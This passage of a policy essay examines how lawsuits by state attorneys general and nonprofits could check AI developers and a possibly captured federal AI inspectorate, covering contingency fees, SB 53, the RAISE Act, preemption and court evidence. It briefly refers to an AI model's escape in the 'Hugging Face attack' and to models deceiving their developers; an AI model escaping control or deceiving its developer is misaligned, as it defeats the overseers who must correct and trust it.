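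The arrangement can distort a case, because a firm paid a share of the money recovered earns nothing from an order that only makes the company behave better. Suppose a state could settle for either $100 million or $10 million plus strict monitoring of every test. A firm on a 20% fee would earn $20 million from the first settlement and $2 million from the second, even though the second might be better for the state.

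California limits this danger by requiring government lawyers to control the important decisions, including whether to settle. Its Supreme Court set that condition in 2010, when it allowed local governments to use contingency-fee firms in a nuisance case against makers of lead paint. The requirement protects the public only if the government lawyers understand the case well enough to overrule the firm. A state office that depends on the firm for technical advice could have trouble doing so, much as MMS had trouble questioning an operator.

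Lawyers also move between government and nonprofit litigation. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the nonprofits' suit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A government lawyer who can expect a career suing AI companies has less reason to please them than a tester who hopes to work for one.

### Who may sue under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

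California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and forbids them to make materially misleading statements about those risks. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

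SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. SB 53 is not among the statutes on the cover of Bonta's complaint. The Unfair Competition Law is much older and broader, and it lets the state sue a company for breaking almost any other law.

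New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who controls the department, so the attorney general could sue a developer that the office had treated leniently.

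Neither law lets ordinary citizens sue over a violation. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers and lets them sue if their employer retaliates, but it gives them no share of any penalty. An AI engineer who reports a developer may lose valuable stock and get no reward like the $7.5 million Maxwell received under the False Claims Act.

The nonprofits used the Unfair Competition Law to get around this limit. They argue that developing ever more capable models violates California's policy of promoting safe AI (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). But since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. A group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff and money to respond to the practice. The shrimper in Kenneth Abbott's case could not meet a similar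 requirement in federal court. An attorney general does not have to show lost money or property, which is a large advantage when the worst harm has not happened yet.

The nonprofits also cite a California law that bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but a plaintiff still has to prove that the developer did something wrong.

### When an inspector's approval protects the developer

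In most American lawsuits, a company can cite its compliance with government rules as evidence that it was careful, but a jury may still find that it should have done more. Legislators sometimes give the regulator's approval more weight. Two Supreme Court cases about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show how much this matters.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient could not sue under state law over the design of a balloon catheter that had burst inside him during surgery, because the FDA had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm sue over a drug's warning label, even though the FDA had approved the label. Congress had not written the same bar into the law on drugs. The majority also noted that the FDA had limited resources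 to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about their drugs than the agency did, and that lawsuits helped uncover hidden dangers.

That reasoning is stronger for AI, which has fewer inspectors and where developers probably have a larger advantage in knowledge over them. Under a rule like the one in *Riegel*, a captured AI inspectorate that approved a dangerous model could protect its developer from both regulators and juries. A jury could still hear the case under the rule in *Wyeth*.

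California considered something close to the first approach in SB 813. Early versions of the bill, from 2025, would have let private organizations certify AI developers under the attorney general's supervision, and certified developers would have gained a defense against claims for injury or property damage. The attorney general would have been responsible both for approving the certifiers and for suing the companies they certified. The governor has since signed a version of the bill, and its effect on lawsuits depends on how much weight a certificate carries in court. Lawsuits would remain a second check if a certificate only counted as evidence of care, but if it ended the case, the only check left would be the certifier, whom developers might choose partly for leniency.

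A more subtle version came up during the debate over SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, alleged that OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to exempt companies that worked with the federal government on evaluating AI. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that the company had not opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonize it with other standards. If Calvin's description is right, developers could have avoided state requirements backed by fines by cooperating with a federal body that cannot order them to do anything.

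The Unfair Competition Law has its own limited compliance defense. The California Supreme Court decided in 1999 that judges may not call a practice unfair if another law specifically permits it. OpenAI could not use this defense just because SB 53 doesn't forbid a practice, since the law would have to actually permit it. But a future law that expressly allowed certain kinds of testing could block a suit like Bonta's.

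### Federal preemption

Congress could also stop states from acting at all, a step known as preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it that July. In November 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt, in a defense bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). A month later 24 of them objected to a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into whether it could override state AI laws.

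The effect on lawsuits would depend on the wording. A ban on state laws written specifically for AI would block SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it might still let California sue under nuisance and consumer law, which apply to every business. The *Silkwood* ruling suggests that such suits could survive, but it rested partly on Congress having expected lawsuits, and Congress could easily write an AI law that forbids them.

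*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that Democrats won back Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI. They could offer to override state laws in return for a federal inspectorate. A stronger inspectorate might justify giving up some state rules, especially where those rules conflict. Giving up state lawsuits as well would be riskier, because the president could dismiss the inspectorate's leaders but has no power over a state attorney general.

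### Using inspectors' findings in court

A litigator with little expertise could save years by relying on an inspector's report. In civil cases, federal courts generally admit an official investigation's findings, including its conclusions, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. California's state courts are less willing to admit an investigator's conclusions. The office that receives incident reports under SB 53 also does not release them in response to public-records requests, so a private plaintiff would usually have to get them from the developer.

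Congress sometimes bars this use of findings altogether. Plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board or the conclusions of the Chemical Safety Board, which disagreed with Judge Barbier about the blowout preventer. This lets companies speak to investigators with less fear that the resulting report will decide a lawsuit, but victims must pay experts to establish much of the same story again.

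Admitting every inspection finding as evidence would not always help plaintiffs either. A developer could show the jury a favorable report from inspectors who believed whatever the developer told them. If courts admit such reports, plaintiffs need access to the tests and correspondence behind them.

Bonta would have trouble getting evidence from CAISSI. A state court generally cannot force federal employees to testify or hand over official records against their agency's wishes. He could ask the center for the evidence and, if it refused, challenge the refusal in federal court. It would be easier to demand OpenAI's copies of what it and the center had sent each other.

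### How independent the litigators are

The strongest argument for giving state lawyers a role is that they do not need an AI developer's goodwill to get their next case, and few of them are likely to want a research job at OpenAI. But the state that employs them has a financial interest in the industry. In 2026 California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. MMS was in a similar position because it collected revenue from the companies it inspected.

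Bonta had earlier reached an agreement with OpenAI that let it complete its change into a for-profit business. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked him to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). An official who has approved a company's structure has some reason to avoid finding fault with it later. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that the agreement had not made him unwilling to confront OpenAI, though it doesn't show whether he would have acted sooner without the agreement.

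Having many attorneys general also helps, because a company that wins over one state still has to worry about the others, as in the model with several public interest groups. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about its business practices (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Fifteen states other than California have demanded that the company preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Attorneys general can share costs and evidence, and not all of their states depend on the AI industry as much as California does.

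AI developers can also use lawsuits to compel evidence from their critics. In 2025, during its lawsuit against Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and another small group, The Midas Project. The groups said it demanded their communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Calvin called this intimidation. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind the groups. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly said that "this doesn't seem great." Whatever OpenAI's motive, a large company can afford the legal costs much more easily than a small charity, and such subpoenas may make the company's former employees more reluctant to talk.

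### Delay, thin expertise and silence

Bonta sued within four months of the attack, but a final judgment could take years. The lead-paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. By the time a judge rules on OpenAI's tests from July 2026, the company may have replaced both the models and the testing methods. A temporary order could come much sooner, although Florida had already waited about two months for a decision on its motion.

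Finding independent experts is a problem both during a case and after it. Bonta will need experts to explain what a careful developer would have done, and many people who know that have worked for an AI developer. METR's staff would be obvious candidates, but an evaluator who testifies against OpenAI might not be invited to test its next model. Academics would be more independent, though fewer of them have seen how leading developers run their tests. If Bonta wins, someone will also have to check that OpenAI's new monitoring works. The court could appoint an outside monitor, as in BP's criminal case, but the monitor would probably come from the same small field.

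Lawyers also tend to sue over incidents that people have heard of. OpenAI had announced the attack and published a report on it. A competitor that had a similar escape and kept quiet would have given Bonta much less evidence. The nonprofits' suit targets developers more evenly because it covers five of them, but a request to freeze all progress gives the judge little reason to examine which one is the most careless.

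The most serious objection is that lawsuits may lead developers to write less down and tell inspectors less. There is good evidence of this in cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often ran the investigations so that the results would stay confidential, and sometimes told the technical experts not to write a report. The companies' own security staff could then miss the lessons. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, and nobody has measured it at AI developers, but they have the same incentive.

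The damage would be greatest where disclosure is voluntary. CAISSI can't penalize a developer that stops sharing its failures, so it could lose a lot of information if developers became even slightly more afraid of lawsuits. An inspectorate that could demand records and punish false statements would lose less. Legislators could also reduce the fear by barring plaintiffs from using a prompt, honest incident report as evidence in damages suits, while letting them prove the same facts from other evidence. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had less reason to regret its technical report, and Bonta could still have sued.

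Money penalties are limited by what a developer can pay. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, even the richest developer could not pay for the worst harm it might cause. Court orders to test safely matter more in such cases, and they are the part of California's suit for which technical expertise is most important.

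### Suing the inspectors

A lawsuit against OpenAI checks OpenAI, but the public learns about the inspectors from it only by accident, for example if discovery produces a message showing that a CAISSI tester warned the company and then did not follow up. The BP litigation revealed little of this kind about MMS.

Lawsuits can check the inspectorate itself only if someone can sue it. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to act against one company. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can force an agency to act only where the law requires a specific step. Until Congress gives CAISSI duties by statute, courts have almost nothing to enforce.

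States have done better when they challenged a general refusal to regulate. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to give a proper legal reason for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The ruling came eight years after the first petition, and the agency still had to write the rules. An attorney general is less likely to sue an agency of their own state. California's attorney general usually represents state agencies, and would normally defend the Office of Emergency Services if someone sued it for ignoring incident reports.

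The Clean Water Act is a useful model because it lets people affected by pollution sue both the polluter and the Environmental Protection Agency, if the agency fails to perform a mandatory duty. They must give 60 days' notice, which lets the agency act first, and they cannot sue the polluter if the government is already diligently pursuing the case in court. That exception prevents duplicate suits, but a captured agency could use it to protect a company by bringing a weak case and settling it cheaply. An AI law that copied the exception would need judges to review the settlement, not just check that the agency had filed a case.

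Outsiders can already use the Freedom of Information Act to request CAISI's records, and can sue if it refuses, without showing that anyone has harmed them. But the act exempts confidential business information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly. Most of what a developer tells the center about an unreleased model would probably fall within it.

A duty to publish would be simpler to enforce. If Congress required the center to release a summary of each evaluation within 60 days, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, outsiders could go to court if it missed the deadline. They could also compare the summary with what the developer later disclosed in a lawsuit. Under that rule, the White House officials who told the center in the summer of 2026 to stop publishing would have needed a legal exception for every report they held back.
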